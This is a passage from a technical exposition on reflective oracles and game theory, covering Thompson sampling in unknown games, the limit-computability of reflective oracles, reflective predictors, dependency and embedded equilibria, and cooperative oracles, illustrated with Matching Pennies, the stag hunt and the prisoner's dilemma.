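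The reply works for idealised players with a shared oracle, but it is less helpful for real players, who have no device to adjust their forecasts until their options tie exactly. Real players may not need such a device, because an exact tie is necessary only if they strictly maximise their payoffs, as Foster and Young assume. Players who accept any option within ε of the best payoff can also randomise when their options nearly tie.

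### When the players do not know the game

So far the players have known their payoffs and that they are playing a repeated game. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein also considered players who know neither, and who may not even know that there are other players. Each player only takes actions and receives observations and rewards. The players may also be in one endless game whose rules change over time, instead of repeating the same round.

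A player in this position can start with a prior over all environments that a program with the oracle can produce. If such a program can compute the game and the other players' strategies, together they make up one of these environments, so the prior still contains a grain of truth. But maximising expected payoff no longer guarantees an equilibrium, because a player may never try the actions she would learn from.

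Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein show this with Matching Pennies. Player 1 repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always shows heads, so player 1 wins two thirds of the time and player 2 one third. Player 1 could win every round by always showing heads, and player 2 could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. But suppose each player's prior gives probability 0.9 to a "hell" in which any departure from her pattern brings a reward of 0 forever. Departing then has an expected payoff of at most 0.1 per round, which is less than the one third or two thirds that each patient player gets by carrying on. So neither ever departs, and neither finds evidence against hell. Each learns to predict accurately what she will see if she carries on, but they are not playing an equilibrium.

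This cannot happen in Theorem 21, because players who know the payoffs of Matching Pennies know that there is no hell. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein conclude that for unknown games, any useful convergence result about Bayesian maximisers requires further assumptions about the maximisers' priors.

A player can explore more by using Thompson sampling, a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933. It works as follows:

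1. Draw one environment at random, using the player's current probabilities.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for a certain number of rounds, as if it were the true one.
3. Update the probabilities on everything observed so far, and draw again.

The number of rounds in step 2 is the effective horizon, the time after which only a small fraction ε of the future's value remains. If each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, about half the value lies in the first 7 rounds and about nine tenths in the first 22. As the game goes on, ε shrinks towards 0, so the player follows each policy for longer and tests it more thoroughly.

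A Bayesian maximiser weighs hell against the other possibilities and decides every time that departing from her pattern isn't worth the risk. A Thompson sampler with the same beliefs draws an environment without hell about one time in ten, and if another pattern is better in that environment, she tries it. The chance that 20 draws all include hell is about 12 per cent. Once she departs from her pattern and nothing terrible happens, the probability she assigns to hell collapses.

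Exploring by Thompson sampling is dangerous if the environment contains traps the player can't escape. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that the expected gap between the player's future payoff and the best she could still achieve shrinks to 0. Once she is in such a trap, she counts as optimal because she can no longer do any better. The guarantee therefore doesn't limit how much she loses while learning.

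Theorem 24 of Wyeth and colleagues' paper, which restates a 2016 result, applies to any game that a program with the oracle can produce. If all the players use strategies that need only the oracle and are asymptotically optimal in mean, then for every ε above 0, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. This is because the other players and the game together form an environment in which the player's strategy is asymptotically optimal, so the expected gap between its value and that of a best response tends to 0. Because this gap is never negative, it cannot often be large when its average is small. For example, if the average gap is 0.001, the probability that it exceeds 0.05 is at most 2 per cent.

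The theorem applies only if the oracle is enough to carry out Thompson sampling. Otherwise, a Thompson sampler would be an opponent that other Thompson samplers had ruled out in advance. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the oracle is enough if the prior's weights add up to 1 and a program can compute them to any accuracy. If the weights added up to less than 1, the random draw would sometimes fail to produce an environment.

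Theorem 27 shows that, for a suitable choice of oracle, these strategies are limit-computable: a program can approximate them ever more closely, but how close it is at any stage is unknown. The same strategies work for every computable game, so the players don't have to be designed for a particular one. The result is weaker than Theorem 21 in one respect, since each player is only increasingly likely to be near a best response at any given time. Thompson samplers also do not maximise expected payoff when they explore, so the theorem does not show that players who always maximise it would reach equilibrium in an unknown game.

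It also does not guarantee a good equilibrium. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which contains the proofs for the 2016 paper, notes that two Thompson samplers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may not end up cooperating, because confessing in every round is also an equilibrium. The equilibrium they reach depends on their priors and the environments they draw.

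## Can a reflective oracle be computed?

The results so far rely on the players having a reflective oracle. An ordinary computer can replace the oracle if the players need answers to only a short list of queries. No program can replace it for every query, but one program gives provisional answers that eventually settle on those of a reflective oracle.

### Turning queries into a game

A reflective oracle produces equilibria, and Fallenstein and colleagues show that equilibria also produce reflective oracles. Their Theorem 5.1 applies to any finite list of *n* queries that is closed and bounded. A list is closed if the machines on it only send queries that are also on it, and bounded if no machine on it calls the oracle more than a fixed number of times, B. For any such list, there is a game with *n*(2B + 1) players in which every equilibrium gives answers that are reflective on the list.

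Each player has two actions, 0 and 1, and one of three roles:

- Each query has a main player, whose probability of taking action 1 is the oracle's probability of answering 1.
- Each main player has B copy players, who use the same probability but choose independently. They stand in for separate calls to the oracle.
- Each copy player has an auxiliary player, whose payoffs force the copy to use the main player's probability.

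A main player's payoff for action 0 is the query's threshold *p*. Her expected payoff for action 1 is the probability that the machine outputs 1. Her best response therefore follows the reflection conditions: action 1 if the machine's probability is above *p*, action 0 if it is below, and any mixture if the two are equal.

Each call needs its own copy of the player so that her average payoff for action 1 equals the probability that the machine outputs 1. Suppose a machine sends the same query twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 1. If each answer is 1 with probability *x*, the machine outputs 1 with probability *x*². The main player's payoff for action 1 is 1 if two of her copies both take action 1, and 0 otherwise, so its average is *x*². Using a single copy's action for both calls would give an average of *x*.

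A copy player gets 1 for matching his auxiliary player. The auxiliary player gets 1 if she matches the main player and the copy player doesn't match the main player. Suppose the main player takes action 1 with probability *x* and the copy player with probability *y*. The auxiliary player expects *x*(1 − *y*) from action 1 and (1 − *x*)*y* from action 0, and the difference is *x* − *y*. If *y* were below *x*, she would always take action 1 and the copy player would match her, so *y* would be 1, which can't be below *x*. If *y* were above *x*, both would take action 0, so *y* would be 0, which can't be above *x*. So *y* equals *x* in every equilibrium.

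The liar machine gives the smallest interesting game. It has one query and makes one call, so there are three players.

| Player | Payoff for action 1 | Payoff for action 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 if the copy takes action 0, otherwise 0 | 0.5 |
| Copy | 1 if the auxiliary player takes action 1, otherwise 0 | 1 if the auxiliary player takes action 0, otherwise 0 |
| Auxiliary | 1 if the main player takes action 1 and the copy takes action 0, otherwise 0 | 1 if the main player takes action 0 and the copy takes action 1, otherwise 0 |

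The copy plays action 1 with the same probability *x* as the main player, so she expects 1 − *x* from action 1 and 0.5 from action 0. If *x* were below one half, action 1 would be better and *x* would have to be 1, while if *x* were above one half, action 0 would be better and *x* would have to be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so *x* must be exactly one half.

For the copying machine, which outputs whatever the oracle answers, only the main player's payoffs change. Action 1 now gives a payoff of 1 if the copy also takes action 1 and 0 otherwise, while action 0 still gives 0.5. This is a stag hunt with the copy as the other hunter, so the main player's three equilibrium strategies match the machine's three consistent answers.

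The liar machine needs a copy even though it makes only one call. If the main player's payoff depended on her own action instead of the copy's, action 1 would always give her 0 and action 0 would give her 0.5. She would always take action 0, and the oracle would wrongly predict that the machine outputs 0.

### How hard is it to find the answers?

Any method of finding Nash equilibria can also find the answers to such a list, by Theorem 5.1. The reverse holds too, because the agents described earlier turn any finite game with rational payoffs into such a list. Matching Pennies becomes two queries. Each player's machine E runs the other player's program twice, so B is 2, and turning the queries back into a game gives ten players instead of two. This translation can make a problem much larger, because a payoff table for ten players with two actions each has 1,024 rows.

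Exact answers may be irrational. Suppose a machine asks twice whether it outputs 1 with probability above one half, and outputs 0 if both answers are 1 and 1 otherwise. It outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*². By the same reasoning as for the liar machine, this must be one half, so *x* is 1/√2, or about 0.707, which no fraction equals. A program can still find such answers exactly. The conditions for an equilibrium of a finite game with rational payoffs are polynomial equations and inequalities, and general methods exist for solving these, though they can take impractically long. (Prasad's negative result doesn't apply here, because it needs a wider range of payoffs.)

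A two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities. Chen and Deng (2006) proved in *Settling the Complexity of Two-Player Nash Equilibrium* that finding an exact equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, for the same kind of reason that a path with a beginning must also have an end in a finite network of one-way steps, where each point has at most one step in and one step out. We can find the end by following the path, but the path may be exponentially long. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

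Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) showed in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that finding an approximate equilibrium, or ε-Nash equilibrium, of a game with three or more players is also PPAD-complete if ε can be extremely small. Their proof uses small groups of players whose equilibrium strategies copy, add and multiply numbers, and these groups are much like the copy and auxiliary players. Both results concern the hardest games, and equilibria of many particular games are easy to find.

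An approximate equilibrium is also less useful here, because it doesn't give a reflective oracle. If both players in the stag hunt choose stag with probability 0.52, neither can gain more than 0.0096 by changing strategy, so they are at an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.01. But each hunter's machine outputs 1 with probability 0.51, so a reflective oracle would have to answer 1 every time, while an oracle built from this equilibrium answers 1 only 52 per cent of the time.

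### Why no program can answer every query

Suppose a program could calculate, to within 0.1, the probability that a reflective oracle answers 1 to any given query. Then we could build a machine T that uses this program to calculate the oracle's probability of answering 1 to the query (T, 0.5). T outputs 0 if the result is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The calculation is deterministic, so T always gives the same output. If that output is 1, the oracle must always answer 1, so the calculation gives at least 0.9 and T outputs 0. If the output is 0, the oracle must always answer 0, so the calculation gives at most 0.1 and T outputs 1. Both cases are contradictory, so no such program exists.

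T differs from the liar machine only in calculating the oracle's probability instead of calling the oracle. The liar machine receives one random bit, which doesn't reveal the probability that produced it. The argument would also apply to an ordinary program that imitated the oracle by flipping coins, because another program could calculate its probabilities by going through the possible coin flips.

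### A search that settles in the limit

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* proves that some reflective oracle is nevertheless limit-computable. For example, whether a program halts is limit-computable. We can run the program, answer "no" while it keeps going, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The answer changes at most once and is eventually right, but we can't tell whether a "no" is final.

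The proof numbers all the queries and builds an oracle in stages. At stage *k*, a search assigns each of the first *k* queries a probability that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It then runs the machines in those queries, using the assigned probabilities for the oracle's answers, and cuts off any run that takes more than *k* steps or sends a query beyond the first *k*. With a small allowance for rounding, the completed runs give a lower bound on the probability that each machine outputs 1, and another on the probability that it outputs 0. If the lower bound for 1 is above the query's threshold, the assigned answer must be 1 with certainty, and a similar check applies to 0.

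If an assignment passes, the search moves on to stage *k* + 1, where it gives the next query a probability and may change each earlier probability by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. If no continuation passes, the search backtracks and tries a different assignment.

Suppose the liar machine's query comes first and the search starts by giving it probability 0. If the machine needs 20 steps to finish, the early checks find nothing wrong. At stage 20 the machine finishes and the mistake appears, because the machine outputs 1 when it receives the answer 0. The search may have raised the probability towards one half by then, but the permitted moves are too small to reach it. Every continuation fails, and the search has to return to the first stage. Starting from 1 fails in the same way, so one half is the only starting value left.

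The search can't run out of options, because the earlier existence theorem guarantees that a reflective oracle exists, and rounding off its probabilities gives an assignment that passes at every stage. Each stage has only finitely many possible assignments, so the search revises each stage only finitely often. The assignments that remain converge to a reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues adapted the search to the single-number definition and to machines with more than two outputs, by adding checks that each machine's answers fit a single probability distribution.

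The order in which the search tries its options can determine which equilibrium the players reach. If the queries of the two players in the stag hunt come first on the list, both will hunt stag if the search tries 1 first and hare if it tries 0 first.

The proof that a reflective oracle isn't a halting oracle also relies on limit-computability. A halting oracle can determine whether an approximation will ever again change by more than a given amount, because a program that searches for such a change halts only if there is one. We could therefore use a halting oracle to calculate the limit-computable oracle's probabilities to within 0.1. If a program could decide halting with any reflective oracle, it could do the same calculation using the limit-computable oracle itself, and machine T would produce the same contradiction as before.

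### What limit-computable strategies are worth

If the players share a limit-computable reflective oracle, they can carry out every computable strategy and some uncomputable ones, including ζ, the mixture that the learning players used as a prior. By Nachbar's argument, no ordinary program can calculate ζ's forecasts, because another program could then use them to stay unpredictable.

All the strategies in the class are limit-computable, because approximating the oracle also approximates the behavior of programs that use it. But the class leaves out some limit-computable strategies. We can build one by going through the list of programs and, in round *t*, taking an action that program *t* is not certain to take. We approximate program *t*'s probability of heads, switch to tails whenever the approximation rises above two thirds, and switch to heads whenever it falls below one third. The approximation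 converges, so the choice eventually stops changing, and the result is a deterministic strategy that differs from every strategy on the list.

The class therefore lies strictly between the computable strategies and the limit-computable ones. This is enough for the earlier results about long games, in which every computable game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in limit-computable strategies.

Not every reflective oracle is limit-computable, so it matters which one the players share. An oracle may treat a machine that never halts as outputting 1 with any probability from 0 to 1. Because there are only countably many programs, most numbers in that range are not limit-computable, and an oracle that uses one of them isn't limit-computable either.

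Limit-computability is still far from a practical procedure, because there is no general way to know when the search has made its last revision to the answer a player needs. If a machine runs for a million steps before calling the oracle, a wrong assignment can remain for a million stages. The search space is also enormous, with about 10³⁰ possible assignments for the first ten queries alone at stage 10.

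Players who stop computing the oracle early may not reach a Nash equilibrium. If one hunter stops before a revision and the other stops after it, they have different oracles, and one may hunt the stag alone. If they stop at the same stage, they agree on the oracle's answers, but those answers may not form an equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, a player who always stops at a fixed stage is an ordinary program, which an opponent with more time can analyse. If the oracle's provisional answer at that stage is still 0 or 1, the opponent can predict the player's move and win every time.

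Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein call their solution purely theoretical, but suggest that computable approximations could lead to practical methods. The search itself is of little help in developing such approximations, because it gives no measure of how good a provisional answer is.

### Learning from incomplete models

The forecasts of ordinary Solomonoff induction are also only limit-computable in general. Kusum explains that giving the programs an oracle with fixed answers doesn't solve this, because the best predictor for those programs is still only limit-computable, even with access to the oracle. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor belongs to the class it predicts, so programs can use its forecasts to construct further hypotheses.

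Kusum uses this to show that the reflective predictor can learn a rule that describes only part of what happens. Suppose hunter 2 repeats her previous day's choice on every even day, but no program can describe her choices on odd days. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane constructed a sequence in which each even bit repeats the bit before it, and chose the odd bits using the predictor's own forecasts. At infinitely many even positions, the predictor gives the correct bit a probability that stays clearly below 1. A normalised version of the predictor avoids this failure.

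Kusum's theorem covers any rule that gives computable lower and upper limits for the probability of the next bit. On the even days above, both limits are 1 if hunter 2 hunted stag the day before and 0 if she hunted hare. On odd days the limits are 0 and 1, which allow any probability. If the rule is correct, the reflective predictor's forecasts almost certainly converge to the permitted range.

To prove this, Kusum takes the predictor's forecasts and moves each one that falls outside the range to the nearest permitted value. The corrected forecasts are another hypothesis in the class, so they can outperform the predictor by only a limited total amount. If the predictor kept missing the range by a fixed margin, their advantage would grow forever. The limit depends on K + C, where K is the length of the shortest description of the rule and C is a constant. If K + C is 100 bits, the expected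 number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.5 is below 139 over the whole infinite sequence.

A similar argument shows that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence. For example, we can look at the days when it gives stag a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, with less weight on forecasts near the ends of that range. If the total weight grows without limit, the weighted frequency of stag gets arbitrarily close to the range. If the frequency instead stayed at least some fixed distance from the range, a hypothesis that slightly raised or lowered these forecasts would gain an unlimited advantage.

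Kusum also constructs a predictor whose forecasts contain enough information to calculate every hypothesis in the class. After each history that consists of some number of 1s followed by a single 0, the construction replaces the predictor's forecast with 1/3 + *p*/3, where *p* is a forecast that one of the hypotheses makes after some history. An ordinary program can recover *p* by multiplying the new forecast by 3 and subtracting 1. Any sequence passes through at most one of these histories, so the change divides its probability by at most 3, and the new predictor still dominates the class.

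A single table of forecasts can therefore replace the oracle as a source of hypotheses. This doesn't make the hypotheses computable, because no ordinary program can calculate the table. Kusum leaves open whether the standard reflective predictor already contains all the information in the table.

### An oracle for a single predictor

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes an oracle that answers questions only about one predictor, the Reflective Universal Inductor. The inductor is a weighted mixture of all programs that can call the oracle, subject to a limit on their calls. Each question is whether, after a given history, the inductor gives a possible next bit a probability above a given threshold. The rule for correct answers is the same as for a reflective oracle.

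The oracle again has to be right about programs that depend on its answers. One such program queries the oracle on whether the inductor gives the next bit a probability above one half of being 1, and outputs the opposite of the answer. A reflective oracle has to answer the liar machine's query with a fair coin flip from the start. The inductor's forecasts for this program can be wrong at first, because the program is only one part of the mixture, but they almost surely converge to the true probabilities of any program in the mixture. The program is certain to output 0 if the inductor gives 1 a probability above one half, and certain to output 1 if that probability is below one half. Either way the forecast is wrong by more than one half, so eventually the inductor must give 1 a probability of exactly one half.

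The inductor's main advantage over a reflective oracle is that when a program gets stuck, it leaves the program's missing probability out of its mixture, as ordinary Solomonoff induction does, rather than dividing it between the possible outputs.

The proposal has two drawbacks. All agents that use the oracle must start from the same prior, whereas a reflective oracle works for agents with different priors. A program must also set a maximum number of oracle calls before producing each bit, and it can't use the oracle to choose that maximum. Comparing the exact values of two actions can take infinitely many calls, so agents can't plan perfectly over an infinite future. They can plan a limited number of steps ahead with a small error, then look further ahead and reduce the error as time passes. These agents also predict their own actions, which affects the equilibria they reach.

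The new oracle isn't computable either, for the same reason that ζ's forecasts aren't. The paper proves that a suitable oracle exists for every prior of the required kind, but doesn't settle whether the prior determines a unique inductor.

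## When do reflective agents play something other than a Nash equilibrium?

The proof that agents who share a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium depends on causal decision theory in only one step, where each agent compares its actions using a model of the world in which its own action changes but the other agents' programs stay the same. This is why even two identical agents both confess in the prisoner's dilemma.

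Agents who reason evidentially treat their own actions as evidence about the others' actions. They can predict each other just as accurately as agents who don't reason this way, but accurate predictions don't have to lead them to a Nash equilibrium.

### Dependency equilibria

Wolfgang Spohn, whose 1982 criticism of game theory came up earlier, defended the causal view for more than twenty years before he changed his mind. *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (Spohn 2003) starts with a probability distribution over pairs of actions, one for each player, and allows the two players' actions to be correlated in any way. If player 1 takes action *a*, player 2 takes action *b* with conditional probability p(*b* | *a*). Player 1's conditional expected payoff from *a* is therefore the sum of p(*b* | *a*) × u(*a*, *b*) over all of player 2's actions *b*,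 where u is player 1's payoff. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every action a player takes with positive probability maximizes that player's conditional expected payoff.

In a Nash equilibrium the players' actions are independent, so the conditional probabilities equal the unconditional ones. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore also a dependency equilibrium.

The definition has to be changed to cover actions with probability zero. If both prisoners are certain to stay silent, the probability that she stays silent given that he confesses is zero divided by zero. Spohn therefore considers a sequence of distributions that give every pair of actions a positive probability and approach the given distribution. He requires the comparison between actions to hold for the limits of their conditional expected payoffs.

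In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a prisoner gets 1 for confessing alone, 0.875 if both stay silent, 0.375 if both confess and 0 for staying silent alone. One distribution in such a sequence could be this:

| | Prisoner 2: silent | Prisoner 2: confess |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner 1: silent** | 0.9898 | 0.0001 |
| **Prisoner 1: confess** | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

If prisoner 1 stays silent, prisoner 2 almost certainly does too, so silence is worth nearly 0.875. If prisoner 1 confesses, prisoner 2 confesses with probability 0.99, so confession is worth about 0.38. Suppose the probability of mutual confession shrinks towards 0, while the probability of each mixed pair stays equal to the square of that probability. In the limit, both prisoners are certain to stay silent, silence is worth 0.875, and confession is worth 0.375. Mutual silence is therefore a dependency equilibrium, although it is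 not a Nash equilibrium.

Mutual confession is also such an equilibrium, and there are others between it and mutual silence. Suppose both prisoners stay silent with probability 1/3, both confess with probability 1/3, and each of the two outcomes in which only one confesses has probability 1/6. When prisoner 1 stays silent, prisoner 2 also stays silent two thirds of the time, which gives prisoner 1 an expected payoff of 0.583. When he confesses, she stays silent one third of the time, and his expected payoff is the same. None of these equilibria gives either prisoner more than mutual silence does.

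Spohn proves more generally that a pair of definite actions is a dependency equilibrium if both players like it at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. The proof mixes the pair with that Nash equilibrium, giving the pair nearly all the probability. A player who takes a different action can then infer that the players are in the Nash part of the mixture, where she can't expect more than the Nash payoff.

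Dependency equilibrium also allows some odd results. In Matching Pennies, the coins can always match, with heads and tails equally likely, which correlated equilibrium rules out. Player 2 loses every time, but neither face gives him a better expected result, because player 1 always shows the same one. In the stag hunt, both hunting stag and both hunting hare remain equilibria, so the hunters can't work out which to expect just by treating actions as evidence.

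### An agent that models its own decision

Spohn argues that the actions of players who choose separately can be correlated even though neither influences the other, because the actions can have a common cause. Standard decision theory leaves out this possibility because it treats the agent's own actions as uncaused. An uncaused action can be correlated only with its effects, so players who know that they can't influence each other must treat their actions as independent, which leads to Nash equilibrium.

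Spohn's reflexive decision theory includes the agent's decision in her model of the world. The decision consists of the beliefs and desires that cause her action, and it may also have other effects. If we simplify the model by leaving the decision out, the action appears to cause those other effects, although the decision causes both. Spohn argues that a rational agent should take these apparent effects of her action into account.

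Spohn's first example is the toxin puzzle. A neuroscientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you sick for three hours, and a brain scanner reliably detects whether you have the intention. Once the money has arrived, you have no reason to drink, and since you know this now, you seemingly can't form the intention. On Spohn's analysis, a single decision today causes both the scanner's result and tomorrow's drinking. Deciding to drink brings $10,000 and three hours of sickness, while deciding not to brings neither, so you should decide to drink and not reconsider.

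This differs from choosing whatever would be the best news. Suppose a gene causes both lung cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Someone who enjoys smoking should smoke, because the gene influences her decision, not the other way around. Abstaining might look like good news about her genes, but it would tell her nothing new because she already knows her own desires.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Spohn gives each prisoner a decision of this kind and supposes that the two decisions are entangled. Each decision forms over time, so each can influence the other, but the prisoners' actions don't affect each other. Spohn thinks that a shared understanding of what is rational should be enough to connect their decisions without communication, and that the connection should take the form that is best for both, which is mutual silence.

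Spohn presents the causal objection in an imaginary dialogue. A prisoner in her cell can still break the connection. If the other stays silent, she gets 1 for confessing and only 0.875 for keeping to her decision. Spohn's spokesman calls this the hardest question of all. In the toxin puzzle, an agent who isn't fully decided loses the money, but a prisoner who breaks her commitment harms only the other prisoner. The spokesman suggests that violating a joint commitment might still be irrational for the individual. He then makes the weaker claim that the players may represent their decisions as entangled, and ends up unsure what he believes.

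His reply explains how decisions could be correlated without backward causation, but it gives two strangers little reason to think theirs are. The case for correlation is stronger for two copies of one program in the same situation, because they will make the same decision whether or not they have any theory about it.

### A definition that admits too much

Participants in the May 2015 Stanford workshop that considered correlated oracles also defined evidential equilibria, and their definition is close to Spohn's. Each player approximately maximises conditional expected payoff under a distribution over everyone's actions, and the permitted error shrinks to zero along a sequence of distributions. Mutual silence is an evidential equilibrium for the same reason as before.

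The definition also allows some strange outcomes. In Matching Pennies, suppose both players show heads with probability 1 − ε and both show tails otherwise. Because their choices always match, Player 2 loses whichever face he shows, so he has nothing to gain from changing. As ε goes to zero, both players show heads for certain, and this counts as an equilibrium. In effect, the definition lets us discourage a player from taking an unused action by inventing a response to it.

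We could fix this by requiring exact maximisation at every step of the sequence, with every combination of actions having positive probability. This excludes the outcome where both coins always show heads. It still allows mutual silence, because we can approach it through distributions like the one with thirds and sixths, where silence and confession are exactly equally good.

But the repair is too strict for other games. If every action has positive probability and every player maximises exactly, all of a player's actions must be equally good. Suppose a hare is worth 1.2 to each hunter. Stag is never worth more than 1, so no distribution meets both conditions. The repaired definition therefore gives this game no equilibrium, although both hunters should hunt hare.

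### Agents that learn about themselves

Neither definition specifies where a player's conditional probabilities come from. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* derives them from learning. Its agents start with a prior over "universes", which are complete probabilistic descriptions of how the agent and everything around it will behave. An agent updates this prior on its observations and on its own actions. If the prior gives some probability to the other player being a copy, then choosing to stay silent raises the probability the agent assigns to the other player staying silent.

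The agent calculates its expected payoff conditional on each action and takes the one with the highest, which the paper calls an embedded best response. These calculations only make sense if the agent gives every possible history and action a positive probability beforehand, a condition the paper calls a grain of uncertainty. A sufficiently wide prior satisfies this condition.

A set of strategies and beliefs is an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

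- Each player's strategy is an embedded best response to her own beliefs.
- The probabilities that her beliefs give to any set of histories differ by at most ε from the true ones.

The exact version sets ε to zero and, like Spohn's definition, uses limits to define the conditional probabilities for actions a player never takes.

The paper's main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players care only about the current round. A prisoner gets 3 for confessing alone, 2 if both stay silent, 1 if both confess and 0 for staying silent alone. Each player assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise assumes the other's strategy is drawn independently from the same prior.

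Confessing adds 1 to a player's payoff whatever the other player does, and the other player's silence adds 2. A player should therefore stay silent if doing so raises the probability that the other stays silent by more than one half. Under these beliefs, it raises that probability by exactly the probability that the other is a copy, so a player stays silent if she is more than 50 per cent confident that she is facing a copy.

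Suppose α is 0.1 and the two players are copies. They confess at first, and each round in which they act alike is evidence that they are copies. How fast they learn this depends on how likely an independently drawn strategy was to confess for that long. In this example, that probability halves in each of the first four rounds.

| Rounds of mutual confession so far | Probability that an independent strategy would have confessed throughout | Probability that the other is a copy | Next action |
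|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | confess |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | confess |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.31 | confess |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.47 | confess |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.64 | stay silent |

From the fifth round on, both players stay silent. Grim-trigger strategies don't explain this cooperation, because players who care only about the current round aren't deterred by later punishment. In every Nash equilibrium of this repeated game, both players confess in every round.

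The result depends on the prior. Suppose a total prior probability of 0.2 goes to strategies that keep confessing as long as the other player does. The probability that the other player is a copy then never rises above 0.36, and both players confess forever, which is also a subjective embedded equilibrium. The paper favours a large α because describing a universe with two copies takes roughly half as much information as describing one with two different agents of similar complexity. The strength of this argument depends on the case for preferring short descriptions.

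The convergence theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which everyone sees all past actions. Each player must play an embedded best response, and her prior over the whole universe, including herself, must contain a grain of uncertainty and a grain of truth. Then for every ε above 0, there is a round after which the players' continuing strategies and beliefs form an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium with probability greater than 1 − ε. The theorem parallels Kalai and Lehrer's, except that the players approach an equilibrium in which actions can count as evidence. The paper constructs suitable priors with a reflective oracle or the Reflective Universal Inductor.

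A subjective embedded equilibrium is a subjective Nash equilibrium, an older concept, if each player treats the others as independent of one another and doesn't treat her own action as evidence about theirs. The second condition means that her probabilities for the others' actions, given the history, are the same whichever action she takes. Every player then plays an ordinary best response to beliefs that nothing she observes contradicts, and some Nash equilibrium produces exactly the same course of play. In the example, this happens when α is set to 0, and the players confess forever.

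### What would have happened otherwise?

A causal theorist will object that in round five each prisoner gives up a payoff of 1 that she could have had whatever the other did. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replies that this objection relies on changing one player's strategy while holding the other's fixed, which may be the wrong comparison when the strategies have a common origin. If two players run the same deterministic program on the same inputs, one cannot confess while the other stays silent. To imagine one of them confessing, we have to imagine a different program, which the other would also be running.

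The causal theorist can accept all this and still insist that a choice should depend on what it causes. The two sides disagree about what to hold fixed when an agent considers acting differently, and no convergence theorem can settle that. The paper uses the evidential calculation partly because it allows new ways of cooperating. This shows that the calculation is useful for players in dilemmas, but not that it is rational. The paper also argues that current AI models learn conditional probabilities and don't easily distinguish evidence from causes, which is a better reason to study agents that reason evidentially, whether or not their reasoning is correct.

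The objection is harder to answer when the players aren't copies. Suppose two prisoners run quite different programs, and each believes that the other will confess if and only if she herself does. Both stay silent, so neither observes anything that contradicts her belief, and the prisoners are in a subjective embedded equilibrium. But the beliefs may be false, since if one prisoner confessed, the other might well stay silent.

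The paper therefore defines a stricter concept, the embedded equilibrium. The players share a probability distribution over the joint behaviours that are possible, given how the players are related. If a designer makes both players run the same program, for example, the distribution covers only universes in which they do. When a player considers an action she would never take, she uses this distribution to work out what the others would do. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but the reverse is not true. The stricter concept excludes arbitrary private beliefs about untaken actions, but the shared distribution has to come from outside the theory, much as the particular oracle does in Fallenstein and colleagues' theory.

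### Programs that look for joint improvements

Players can also depart from Nash equilibrium if they keep the reflective oracle but change the program that consults it. A program could use the oracle to estimate both players' action probabilities, including its own, instead of asking which action is best. If a small change in both players' probabilities would make both better off, the program makes its part of the change. Otherwise it uses the probabilities the oracle reported.

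Suppose the oracle reports that each prisoner stays silent with probability one half. Both would gain if both became slightly more likely to stay silent, so the program moves a tenth of its probability to silence. It now stays silent with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55, which makes the report false. A reflective oracle can't give a false report, so it can't give this one. In much the same way as the liar machine, this program rules out every report under which both prisoners could gain by changing their probabilities together. In the prisoner's dilemma they can always do so unless at least one of them is certain to stay silent, so two such programs reach an outcome where at least one is, to within the accuracy of their estimates.

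The outcome may be very unequal. This program stays silent against one that always confesses, and gets nothing. A safer version confesses whenever its expected payoff would otherwise be less than 0.375, the payoff it can guarantee by confessing. When two copies of the safer version play each other, one is certain to stay silent and the other stays silent with probability at least 3/7.

Even the safer version can be exploited. A program that stays silent with a fixed probability of 0.43 gets about 0.95 and leaves the safer version just above 0.375. Another version could require a larger share, but two copies that each require 0.9 can't both get it, so they both confess. Making the program do better against some opponents makes it do worse against others.

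The method also doesn't help in the stag hunt if both hunters begin with hare. If each switches to hunting stag 1 per cent of the time, their expected payoffs fall from 0.5 to about 0.495, because they rarely choose stag together. Since small steps don't improve their payoffs, the programs can remain at an equilibrium that is worse for both. A version that raised its probability of stag anyway could escape, but it would earn less against an opponent who always hunts hare.

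Two copies of the safer version avoid mutual confession because they don't maximise expected payoff, but they won't necessarily reach mutual silence. At least one prisoner is certain to stay silent, so no outcome they can reach is a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. The programs also don't form an equilibrium of the larger game in which people choose programs, because the person whose program is certain to stay silent could gain by submitting the one that stays silent 43 per cent of the time.

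### Cooperative oracles

With the cooperative oracles mentioned earlier, by contrast, the players' programs determine which outcomes are consistent, and a restriction on the oracle selects a good one. If each prisoner matches the other's probability of staying silent, every shared probability from 0 to 1 is consistent, and a cooperative oracle selects 1, which is best for both.

The restriction needs careful wording. An obvious rule is to choose an oracle that can't make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. But suppose a jailer wants the prisoners to serve as long as possible. Any change that helps both prisoners hurts the jailer, so every outcome passes the test. The definition therefore ignores mere spectators. One oracle improves on another for a player if it meets three conditions:

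- It raises her payoff.
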